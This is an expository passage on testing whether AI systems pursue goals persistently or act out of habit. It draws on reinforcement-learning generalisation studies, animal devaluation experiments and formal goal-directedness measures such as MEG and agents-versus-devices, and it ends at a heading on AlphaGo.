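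Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, explain why this can happen. They built a cross-shaped grid in which the agent has to reach the centre. In training, it started at the end of one of the four arms, and the background colour depended on which arm it started in. Along the best routes, the colour alone is enough to predict the right move, so an agent can learn, for example, to go down whenever the background is green. If the agent first wanders around the grid, it sees each colour in places that call for different moves, so it can no longer rely on colour alone. Agents trained this way reached the centre against colours they had never seen, whereas agents trained mainly on the best routes did not. A failure in an unreachable state can therefore come from narrow training rather than from a limit of the system's design.

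### New rules

None of these changes alters the rules. Witty and colleagues treat changes in how actions affect the game as a separate problem, because a policy that was right under the old rules may be wrong under the new ones. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes task generalisation, in which only the reward changes between training and testing, from dynamics generalisation, in which only the dynamics (how one state leads to another) change.

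A change in the dynamics leaves the goal the same but changes how to reach it, as when someone reverses the steering of a car and the driver still wants to get home, whereas a change in the reward changes what the system is supposed to achieve. This matters for the persistence test because a system that keeps pursuing the old goal after the reward changes would fail at task generalisation because it is persistent. The reversed game of tic-tac-toe can count as either kind of change, depending on whether the candidate goal is to win or to get three in a row.

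Some systems can take on a new reward without more training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one method, which stores what a policy leads to separately from what that is worth:

*V*^π(*s*) = Σ *M*^π(*s*, *s*⁺) *r*(*s*⁺)

Here *M*^π(*s*, *s*⁺) is how often the policy π is expected to visit a state *s*⁺ after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less. The reward for that state is *r*(*s*⁺), and the sum runs over all states. Suppose *M* is 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the garden under one policy, and 0.2 and 0.7 under another. If the kitchen has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, the first policy is worth 0.8 and the second 0.2. If the reward moves to the garden, the values become 0.1 and 0.7, and the system can switch to the second policy at once. This shows that the system can accept a new goal, but not that it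 holds on to a goal it already has.

Recent studies still find that many game-playing agents cope badly with small changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the original. For example, one variation of Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a road, stops all the cars. The researchers tested several types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type scored significantly lower than on the originals.

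In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the opponent. Results from ordinary games don't show whether the agent is following the ball or the opponent's paddle. One variation keeps the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball behaves exactly as before, but an agent that relied on the opponent's paddle no longer returns it reliably.

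Blüml and colleagues used people to check whether the variations were harder than the original games. They had 128 participants practise one game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play a variation for 15. People adapted far better than the agents did, which is good evidence that the variations were not harder. But people also bring knowledge from outside the game, such as that a stationary car won't run anyone over.

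The drop varied a lot and was smallest, at 20 percent, for SCoBots, which work with a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, also did worse on the variations but still averaged above expert human level. So a lower score alone doesn't show that an agent has stopped pursuing its goal.

Scores also don't show where an agent went wrong. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) note that researchers still mostly test agents by counting successes in many unseen environments. They propose checking progress state by state. In one of their tasks, a car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The start and the goal both move one unit to the left from each task to the next. From examples of successful drives, they train a function that gives safe states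 numbers of at least 0 and unsafe states negative numbers. The number must fall by more than a fixed amount at every step until the car arrives. If a drive starts at 10 and the number falls by more than 0.5 each time, the car must arrive within 20 steps.

They then run a new agent on unseen tasks and count the states in which it breaks these conditions. Agents with fewer violations also solved more tasks. In a persistence test, this method could distinguish an agent that made steady progress and crashed near the end from one that never set off. But the function learns its measure of progress from the example drives, so it may penalize a sensible detour that none of them contained.

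### An agent as something that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

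Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

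If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. The tester can then change either the cheese or the ice. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the chances swap and the mouse should go left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, it should also try to go left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that adapts to both changes is responding to what its choice leads to, whereas one that always heads for the smell of cheese would adapt only to the first.

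A further change shows which things the mouse wants for their own sake. Suppose the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese should then stop adjusting to how slippery the floor is. If it kept adjusting, that would suggest it also cared about its position for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues use comparisons like these in a procedure for working out which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

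The definition requires that the system be able to detect the change. Kenton and colleagues suppose that the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly and observes it once its behaviour has settled. If the ice changed without warning for a single trial, even a mouse that badly wanted the cheese would go the wrong way. A persistence test has the same requirement, because a system can only respond to changes it can detect.

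Thermostats fail this test. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the temperature dropped below 20 degrees, and would leave it on as the room got colder. A system that wanted the room at 20 degrees, and could learn what the heater now did, would switch it off. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself but forms one together with the process that created it.

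Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by reinforcement. After training, the policy usually no longer changes with experience, so the program would carry on as before if its actions began to have different effects. Training it again in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the learned policy generally does not. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

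The persistence test ignores how a system was made, so a system with a frozen policy can pass. An Amidar agent that kept covering segments after someone filled one in would have passed, even if nothing could change its policy. *Discovering Agents* would still classify that agent as a product of an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a definition that also ignores how a system came about. The definition depends on whether one can consistently interpret a finished machine's internal states as beliefs in a decision problem where the machine sees only part of what is going on.

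### What counts as a policy

The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey argued that the definition in *Discovering Agents* works well once someone has divided the variables into ordinary events and the mechanisms behind them, but that real systems don't come already divided. To apply the definition, one first has to know what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that these questions have right or wrong answers, and thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

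The minimax program for tic-tac-toe, which takes the rules as an input, can be described as adapting its policy or as never adapting it, though it does the same thing either way. If the rules in force are part of the state, the program has a single fixed policy that covers both the ordinary and the reversed game. Its policy changes with the rules if they are treated as part of the environment instead, and it then looks like an agent. A similar question arises for a language model that changes its behaviour in response to its context while its weights stay fixed.

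A co-author of *Discovering Agents* agreed that the method depends on such a division, but replied that repetition gives a natural one. If the same game is played many times, the policy is what stays fixed within a game and can change between games. On this view, a spinal reflex resembles the thermostat because it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. The co-author hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of getting their agency from evolution, design or training. People would qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

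This helps with the mouse, but another commenter pointed out that people can switch policy after a single event, so their policies may change in the middle of a game. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. Its proof that the procedure identifies agents correctly assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which few real agents do. For a persistence test, the practical answer is to write down beforehand what the system takes as input, what can change inside it during the test, and what the tester will alter.

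### Habits in rats and people

Psychologists have two standard tests for telling goal-directed actions from habits. One, outcome devaluation, is the rat test in which the food becomes unattractive. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives it pellets followed by an injection that makes it sick, until it dislikes them. A comparison group gets the pellets and the injection on separate days.
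3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces any pellets.

The last step matters because a rat that received pellets during the test could learn then that pressing leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it can hold back only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A rat that presses out of habit presses as much as the comparison group, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one.

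The other test is contingency degradation, which weakens the link between the action and its result while the result stays as desirable as ever. A standard measure of the link is:

Δ*P* = *P*(result | action) − *P*(result | no action)

In the rat experiment reported in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, a press in any given second had a 0.05 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then also delivered the same pellets with a 0.05 chance in each second without a press. This brought Δ*P* down to 0, so pressing no longer gained the rat anything. Animals typically press less after a change of this kind, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*.

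Contingency degradation mainly tests whether an animal knows how its behaviour relates to the result, and devaluation mainly tests whether it wants the result. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson that a goal-directed action must meet both criteria, which they call belief and desire. Brain damage can also disrupt the response to one procedure but not the other. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, cite studies in which damage to hippocampal structures left rats unresponsive to contingency degradation but still responsive to devaluation.

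In both procedures, the behaviour stops if it was directed at a goal. A rat that wants food and stops pressing once food arrives anyway is still acting in line with its goal. Devaluation removes the goal, so the rat has no reason to continue. Someone who measured only how long a system kept trying would therefore score habitual behaviour above goal-directed behaviour.

An animal may fail to stop because it doesn't know that anything has changed. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. Until then, they apparently could not know that the pellets would be less rewarding.

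The same problem affects research on people. In earlier experiments, volunteers ate one kind of snack until they were full, and many kept pressing the key that earned it. Some researchers took this as evidence of habits that had formed within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with money and made one outcome cost money instead of earning it. This time 71 of 107 participants clearly changed their behaviour. The other 36 changed less and rated the costly outcome as more pleasant than the 71 did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. A tester should therefore have separate evidence that a system registered the change before concluding that it is acting out of habit.

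Practice can turn an action into a habit, at least in rats. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded lever presses can be enough when the lever is always available. But when rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and about half the tones brought none, their pressing was still goal-directed after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. In another experiment, pressing became a habit when every tone brought a reward. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

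Researchers have had trouble producing the same shift in people. Molinero and colleagues trained students to press keys for points, with a 0.6 chance of a reward for pressing and none for holding back. They then raised the chance for holding back to 0.9, so that Δ*P* went from 0.6 to −0.3. In the first experiment, extra practice made no difference to how the students responded to this change. The students' pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for a key with 24 blocks of practice, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for a key with 6.

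Bouton's review also reports that habits depend on their surroundings more than goal-directed actions do, and that a new place or an unexpected reward can bring goal-directed behaviour back. A rat that acts flexibly in a strange box may still press a lever out of habit in its usual one. This complicates any test that relies on unfamiliar situations, because a system could pass it in unusual states and still run on fixed responses in ordinary ones.

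A failure is not conclusive either. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that researchers have no established test that positively identifies a habit. One has to show that a particular stimulus triggers the response, as well as that the response persists when the outcome changes. Similarly, a goal-free account of a machine should predict what the machine will do, not only that it will fail to serve the goal.

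The table assumes that the system can detect each change and is able to respond to it.

| What changes | What a goal-directed system should do | What a habit does |
|---|---|---|
| The state, as when a line segment is already filled | Head for the same goal from the new position | Repeats the practised move, or does nothing useful |
| The effects of actions, as when a heater starts to cool | Choose a different action that still serves the goal | Repeats the old action, even if it now does harm |
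| The value of the outcome, as when food causes sickness | Stop working for that outcome | Carries on |
| The link between action and outcome, as when food comes anyway | Stop the action, while still wanting the outcome | Carries on |

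## Measuring whether a goal explains the behaviour

In an unfamiliar state, a system will often do only some of what its supposed goal requires, so someone has to judge whether it is still pursuing that goal. Researchers have proposed replacing this judgement with a calculation that compares how probable the system's actions would be if it had the goal with how probable they would be under a rival assumption. The result depends a good deal on which rival assumption they choose.

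### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) treat a system as a device when they describe it by a fixed rule that gives an output for each input, and as an agent when they describe it by a goal, meaning the function it optimises. They accept that an observer can describe any system either way, and calculate which description better fits a particular run of behaviour.

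1. List the possible devices. Each device *d* has a prior weight *w*_d, which is how plausible it is before anyone sees the behaviour. The weights add up to 1. Multiply each weight by the probability that *d* would produce the observed actions, and add up the results to get *M*_d.
2. List the possible goals. For each goal *u*, with weight *w*_u, work out the probability of the observed actions if the system usually takes one of the best actions for *u* but makes an error with probability ε. Average this over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so that nobody has to guess how competent the system is. Multiply by the weights and add up the results to get *M*_g.
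3. Treat agents and devices as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

*P*(agent | actions) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

*M*_d and *M*_g are mixtures, each a weighted average over many specific explanations. A mixture that includes many explanations can give only a little weight to each, so neither can win the comparison just by including an explanation for every possible behaviour.

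Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent mixture has four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move can depend only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 combinations, and a fixed rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible rules.

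To apply their formulas to a small example, suppose the triangle is already heading right along an open row, makes 20 more moves to the right towards the red balloon, and has no other equally short route. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, a system with that goal makes 20 correct moves out of 20 with probability 1/21. The goal has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture gives the walk a probability of about 1/84. The device mixture gives it 1/1,771, so the odds are about 21 to 1 in favour of an agent. But the odds favour an agent only because the agent mixture covers fewer possibilities, since "go to the red balloon" and "keep moving right" predict the same 20 moves.

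Suppose a wall now blocks the row, and the shorter way round starts with a move up. If the triangle moves up, the odds rise to about 80 to 1 in favour of an agent. If it pushes against the wall twice, the odds shift to about 11 to 1 in favour of a device. Two moves in a state where the explanations predict different moves can outweigh 20 where they predict the same ones, which is why unfamiliar states are worth testing.

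The table gives Orseau and colleagues' results for six walks. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the walk, so a lower number means a better fit.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls, turning whenever it met one | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
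| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The difference of almost 7 for the straight walk means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The 66-step walk also counts as an agent's, although it took nearly twice as long as necessary, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a simple reactive rule would have been unlikely to get there.

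Neither description fitted the random movement well. The 92 percent probability of being a device means only that the device description fitted slightly less badly, not that the triangle was following a rule. In the wall-following case, the calculation shows that "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the walk much better than a wish to reach a balloon does. It did not test whether the triangle wanted to avoid walls, because that was not one of the four goals.

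For the walk with a switch, Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent's goal to change, with a probability that shrinks as the walk goes on. Without this allowance, the agent mixture scored 92.1, much worse than the device mixture. The allowance is reasonable for testing whether something is an agent, since people do change their minds. But the persistence test measures whether a single goal continues to predict the behaviour, and a system that switched goals in every new situation would fail it. A tester should therefore track the probability of the candidate goal itself, which the method also provides.

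The choice of devices also matters. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would include every device that a computer program can describe and halve its weight for each extra bit in the program. But anyone could then redescribe an agent as a device by including a planner in the program. The planner's code adds a fixed number of bits, so the odds in favour of agency could never rise above a certain limit. They suggest also penalising slow programs. A later definition of goal misgeneralization builds on this comparison of agents with devices.

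### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use pure chance as the rival assumption. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's actions better than random choice would. For a known goal it is:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σₜ ( ln π_β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − ln(1/*n*ₜ) ) ]

- π is the policy of the system under test, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows it.
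- *U* is the utility function that expresses the candidate goal.
- *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the system takes there, and *n*ₜ is the number of actions it could have taken. Σₜ adds up the steps.
- π_β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability that an imperfect pursuer of *U* would take that action.
- β says how reliably this imaginary pursuer picks the better action, and max_β means using whichever value of β predicts the system best.

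The imaginary pursuer follows what researchers call a soft-optimal policy:

π_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(β *Q*(*s*, *b*))

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is roughly the utility expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and then continuing to choose in the same imperfect way. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *b* and makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the pursuer picks the best action more consistently, and when β is negative, it favours actions with lower *Q*.

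This formula comes from the principle of making as few assumptions as possible. Many policies achieve the same average utility, and the soft-optimal policy is the most random of them, so using it assumes only that the system pursues *U* with a certain degree of success. To find the right β, the algorithm raises it when the system earns more utility than the soft-optimal policy and lowers it when the system earns less, until the two match.

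MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. Its MEG is 0.19 nats if it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and 0.69 nats if it always does. Nats are units of information based on natural logarithms. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A system always scores 0 for a goal its actions cannot affect.

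They also ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top edge, and wind sometimes blows the agent one square closer to it. In the first experiment, they made the agent act at random more and more often, and MEG fell towards 0 as expected.

The second experiment used only optimal policies but made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. MEG for the stated goal went down, because success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for a goal when many policies would achieve it. MacDermott and colleagues also had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and MEG for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" described its behaviour better than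 "reach any target square". A tester who gets a low score should therefore consider whether the candidate goal was too broad before concluding that the system has no goal.

The opposite problem arises when a system reaches its goal through an intermediate step. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a target only through some intermediate state, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the target. If a mouse can get cheese only by standing on a particular square, the tester can't use MEG to tell whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese or the square without moving the cheese.

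### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar states

Suppose each step of a task offers two actions. One serves the candidate goal, and it is better than the other by the same amount every time. If a system picks the goal-serving action with probability *p*, the best-fitting soft-optimal policy also picks it with probability *p*, and MEG per step is:

ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A system that always picks the goal-serving action scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The score falls steeply at first. A system that picks that action 75 percent of the time scores about 0.13, which is four fifths lower, and one that picks it half the time scores 0.

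A program that always serves the goal in familiar states and chooses at random in unfamiliar ones scores 0.69 in the familiar states and 0 in the unfamiliar ones. If nine out of ten steps are familiar, the program serves the goal 95 percent of the time, and scoring all the steps together gives 0.49. This combined score looks like strong evidence of a goal but hides the complete failure in unfamiliar states, so the tester needs to calculate the two scores separately.

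MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the states a system visits, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions might help distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit, because a true goal should keep predicting the behaviour when conditions change.

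MEG also scores a system the same whether it consistently serves the goal or consistently does the opposite. With two actions, serving the goal 10 percent of the time scores as much as serving it 90 percent of the time, since β can be negative. This could badly mislead a tester, because an unfamiliar state may be one where the system's old habits work against the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. A tester could also fit β in the familiar states and keep it fixed, as the table does for a system that served the goal 90 percent of the time in those states.

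| How often it serves the goal in unfamiliar states | Score with β fitted again | Score with β fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.51 |
| 10% | 0.37 | −1.39 |

With β fixed, a negative score means that the goal and the system's usual reliability together predict its actions worse than chance. As the 75 percent row shows, the fixed version is stricter on a system that still has the goal but has become clumsier, so both versions are worth reporting.

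The the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of steps. A score of 0.13 per step adds up to 2.6 nats over 20 steps, or odds of about 14 to 1 against random choice, and slightly less after allowing for the fitting of β. A system that made the right choice all 20 times would reach odds of about a million to one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses rotated and mirrored grids, which keep the shortest route the same length, so that the unfamiliar states are as difficult as the familiar ones.

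Even a high score shows only that the system is not choosing at random. The lookup table for tic-tac-toe makes the same moves as the minimax program in ordinary games, so it gets the same MEG. Comparing the system with devices does allow for the possibility that it follows a fixed rule, but the comparison could still favour the agent description, because the goal "win" is much shorter to describe than the table.

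### Learning to recognise goal-directed policies

MEG becomes hard to compute in large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid this by training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. They consider three ways to generate a policy:

- pick one completely at random
- pick a random reward function and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it
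- do the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few states, so that the policy has to look further ahead

The goal-directedness of a policy is the probability that a more goal-directed method would produce it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method would. If the two methods are equally common and a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the more goal-directed one, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

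Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that kept it in the same state, which policies built for a reward did less often. They then fine-tuned versions of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to learn either from every word fragment in a text or from only one or ten, as a rough equivalent of sparse reward. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even on a set of maths problems it had not been trained on.

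The results for small problems fit the definition well. The language model results are harder to interpret, because the classifier may have detected a side effect of the training method unrelated to goals. A persistence test would also need to show that the models rated as more goal-directed kept to their goals in new situations, which Xu and Rivera did not test.

### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they use many of their examples to criticise MEG. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Nothing it does can get it cheese, so its score is 0 however much it wants some. A stone that craves cheese but cannot move also scores 0, as does a mouse that wants to reach a black hole and will fall into it whichever way it goes.

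MacDermott and colleagues can answer these cases fairly easily, because they describe MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The examples are still a useful warning to test a system only where the goal favours some of its available actions over others. Rajcic and Søgaard also think the stone and the black hole might cause less trouble for a measure that compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does.

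Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not accept cream cheese, or cheese it could eat only tomorrow. A tester could create a situation to check each of these, but the list has no natural end, so a test can only compare the goals that someone has thought of.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures cover only one agent in an environment that does not reason about it. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese and one turns away from it. The other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This matters for tests that use games, which usually involve an opponent. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing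 the opponent's policy, which makes the opponent part of the environment, but the result then applies only to play against that opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, as long as people apply them in suitable settings and state the assumptions.

In *The intentional stance*, Daniel Dennett argued that human behaviour has objective patterns that one can describe only from the intentional stance, which means treating humans as having beliefs and desires. He imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics, without ever thinking of them in this way. Dennett argued that the Martians would miss these patterns, so whether humans have beliefs does not depend on how clever the observer is.

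However, several goals may describe the same pattern equally well. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system can be interpreted as acting optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. For any deterministic system, at least one combination makes its behaviour the only optimal one. This is a version of the triviality objection in which the observer can choose the beliefs as well as the goal. McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of interpretations as a strength of their approach because they see the intentional stance as optional.

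### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice by the observer:

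- Someone holding a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also found.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, unless some further principle rules out goals of that kind.
- A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive, but it is also one fixed function that never changes.

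Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

The measures above also depend on a frame of reference. For the triangle, Orseau and colleagues chose which goals were possible and how much of the grid a device could see, and other choices would have given different odds. A measurement can be relative to a frame and still be useful. A car's speed is relative to the road, and speedometers work well because everyone agrees on that frame. Changing the frame after seeing the results, for example by deciding that the stick was part of the person after all, would undermine a persistence test.

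Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for this purpose. They suggest that a tester could choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains behaviour, as Dennett would. But two frames could both predict well and still lead to different conclusions about whether a system is an agent. In that case, a tester can only report the result under each.

### Same goal, different beliefs

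*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that prediction is difficult even if one sets these objections aside. It assumes that an observer knows a system's goal and that the system always chooses what is best according to its own model of the world. It also assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the setting where the observer has watched the system. The observer then tries to predict what the system will do in a new setting.

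Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, A leaves 60 percent of patients healthy and B leaves 40 percent healthy, so the AI prefers A. Some patients have a particular level of blood pressure. The AI is now to treat people who take a second drug that gives everyone this level. The data contain the following facts:

- 40 percent of patients have this level naturally.
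- Under treatment A, all of them recover, which is 40 percent of all patients.
- Under treatment B, half of them recover, which is 20 percent of all patients.

Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure at the new level. Anywhere from none to all of them might recover, so the overall recovery rate in the new setting could be anything from 40 to 100 percent for A, and from 20 to 80 percent for B. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that both fit the original data exactly. In one, A would cure 80 percent of patients in the new setting and B would cure 20 percent. In the other, A would cure 40 percent and B would cure 80 percent. An AI with the goal of helping patients recover would stay with A if it had the first model and switch to B if it had the second.

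This is a serious problem for the persistence test, because the tester has to predict what a system with the goal would do. If the tester expects the AI to stay with A and it switches to B, the tester might conclude that it has lost its goal or never had it, when it is pursuing the same goal with different beliefs.

Bellot and colleagues derive a general condition for when an observer can rule out an action. To rule out B in a simple case like this one, A's lead among patients who already have the new blood pressure, counted as a share of all patients, must exceed the share of patients who don't have it. Here the lead is 20 percentage points and the other patients are 60 percent of the total, so the observer can't rule out B. If 90 percent of patients had the level naturally, the same lead would be enough. Prediction is therefore easier when the new setting resembles something common in the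 old one, and hardest in the very unfamiliar states that a persistence test tends to use.

The paper also shows what makes prediction better or worse. If the system knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data they have from the original setting. Watching the system in several settings narrows the possibilities, as does knowing which things cause which. If the system is pursuing a stand-in for the known goal and nobody knows how the two are related, the observer again can't rule out any action.

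These limits cover every model of the world that fits the data, including very strange ones. Real systems may be more predictable if their training makes some models much more likely than others. But an observer would need evidence that training has this effect, and the behaviour in the original setting doesn't provide it.

As with the mouse on the ice, it helps to let the AI learn what the change does before scoring its behaviour. But each trial makes the new setting more familiar, and after enough trials the AI could simply have learned a new habit.

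## What a goal-directed player does in lost and won positions

A tester who uses losing positions has to work out what the candidate goal requires there, which may be nothing in particular. In a lost chess position, all the moves may be equally bad, and a player who is far ahead may have a dozen winning moves. In either case, a player trying to win may have no reason to prefer one move to another, so aimless play doesn't prove that the player no longer has that goal.

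### When every move loses

The argument has three premises.

1. The player cares only about the result, which is a win, a draw or a loss.
2. It assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply.
3. The position is lost, so the best replies beat every move.

It follows that every move is worth the same as a loss, and a player that perfectly maximises value can pick any of them.

The minimax program for tic-tac-toe is a player of this kind. If its opponent threatens to complete two rows at once, it gives the same score to blocking one row as to ignoring both, so its choice may depend only on the order in which its code lists the squares. A person would block one row and hope that the opponent overlooked the other. A lookup table might contain an entry for blocking, and a tester who expected a block would then rate the table as more determined to win than the minimax program.

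The second premise is often false because real opponents make mistakes. Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C, which all lose against perfect play. Its actual opponent has a 2 percent chance of making a mistake that loses the game after A, a 10 percent chance after B and a 30 percent chance after C. The table shows the player's estimate of its chance of winning under three assumptions about the opponent.

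| Assumed opponent | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Makes a tenth as many mistakes as the real one | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| Makes as many mistakes as the real one | 2% | 10% | 30% |

A player with an accurate view of its opponent should choose C, but a player with the same goal that assumes a perfect opponent has no reason to.

Under the middle assumption, C is still the best move, but a player that estimates its chances roughly could easily miss this. If it plays 100 simulated games after each move, it should win about three after C and one after B. By luck, B will win at least as many games as C in about one comparison out of five. With the real error rates, the player should win about 30 games after C and 10 after B, and B would almost never win more than C.

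Goal-directed players can value a draw differently. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Both programs originally counted a draw as half a win. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), this means that they maximised their expected score rather than their probability of winning. Suppose one move gives a 30 percent chance of a draw, another gives a 12 percent chance of a win, and both otherwise lose. The first has the higher expected score, 0.15 against 0.12, but a player trying only to win would choose the second.

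### AlphaGo's fourth game

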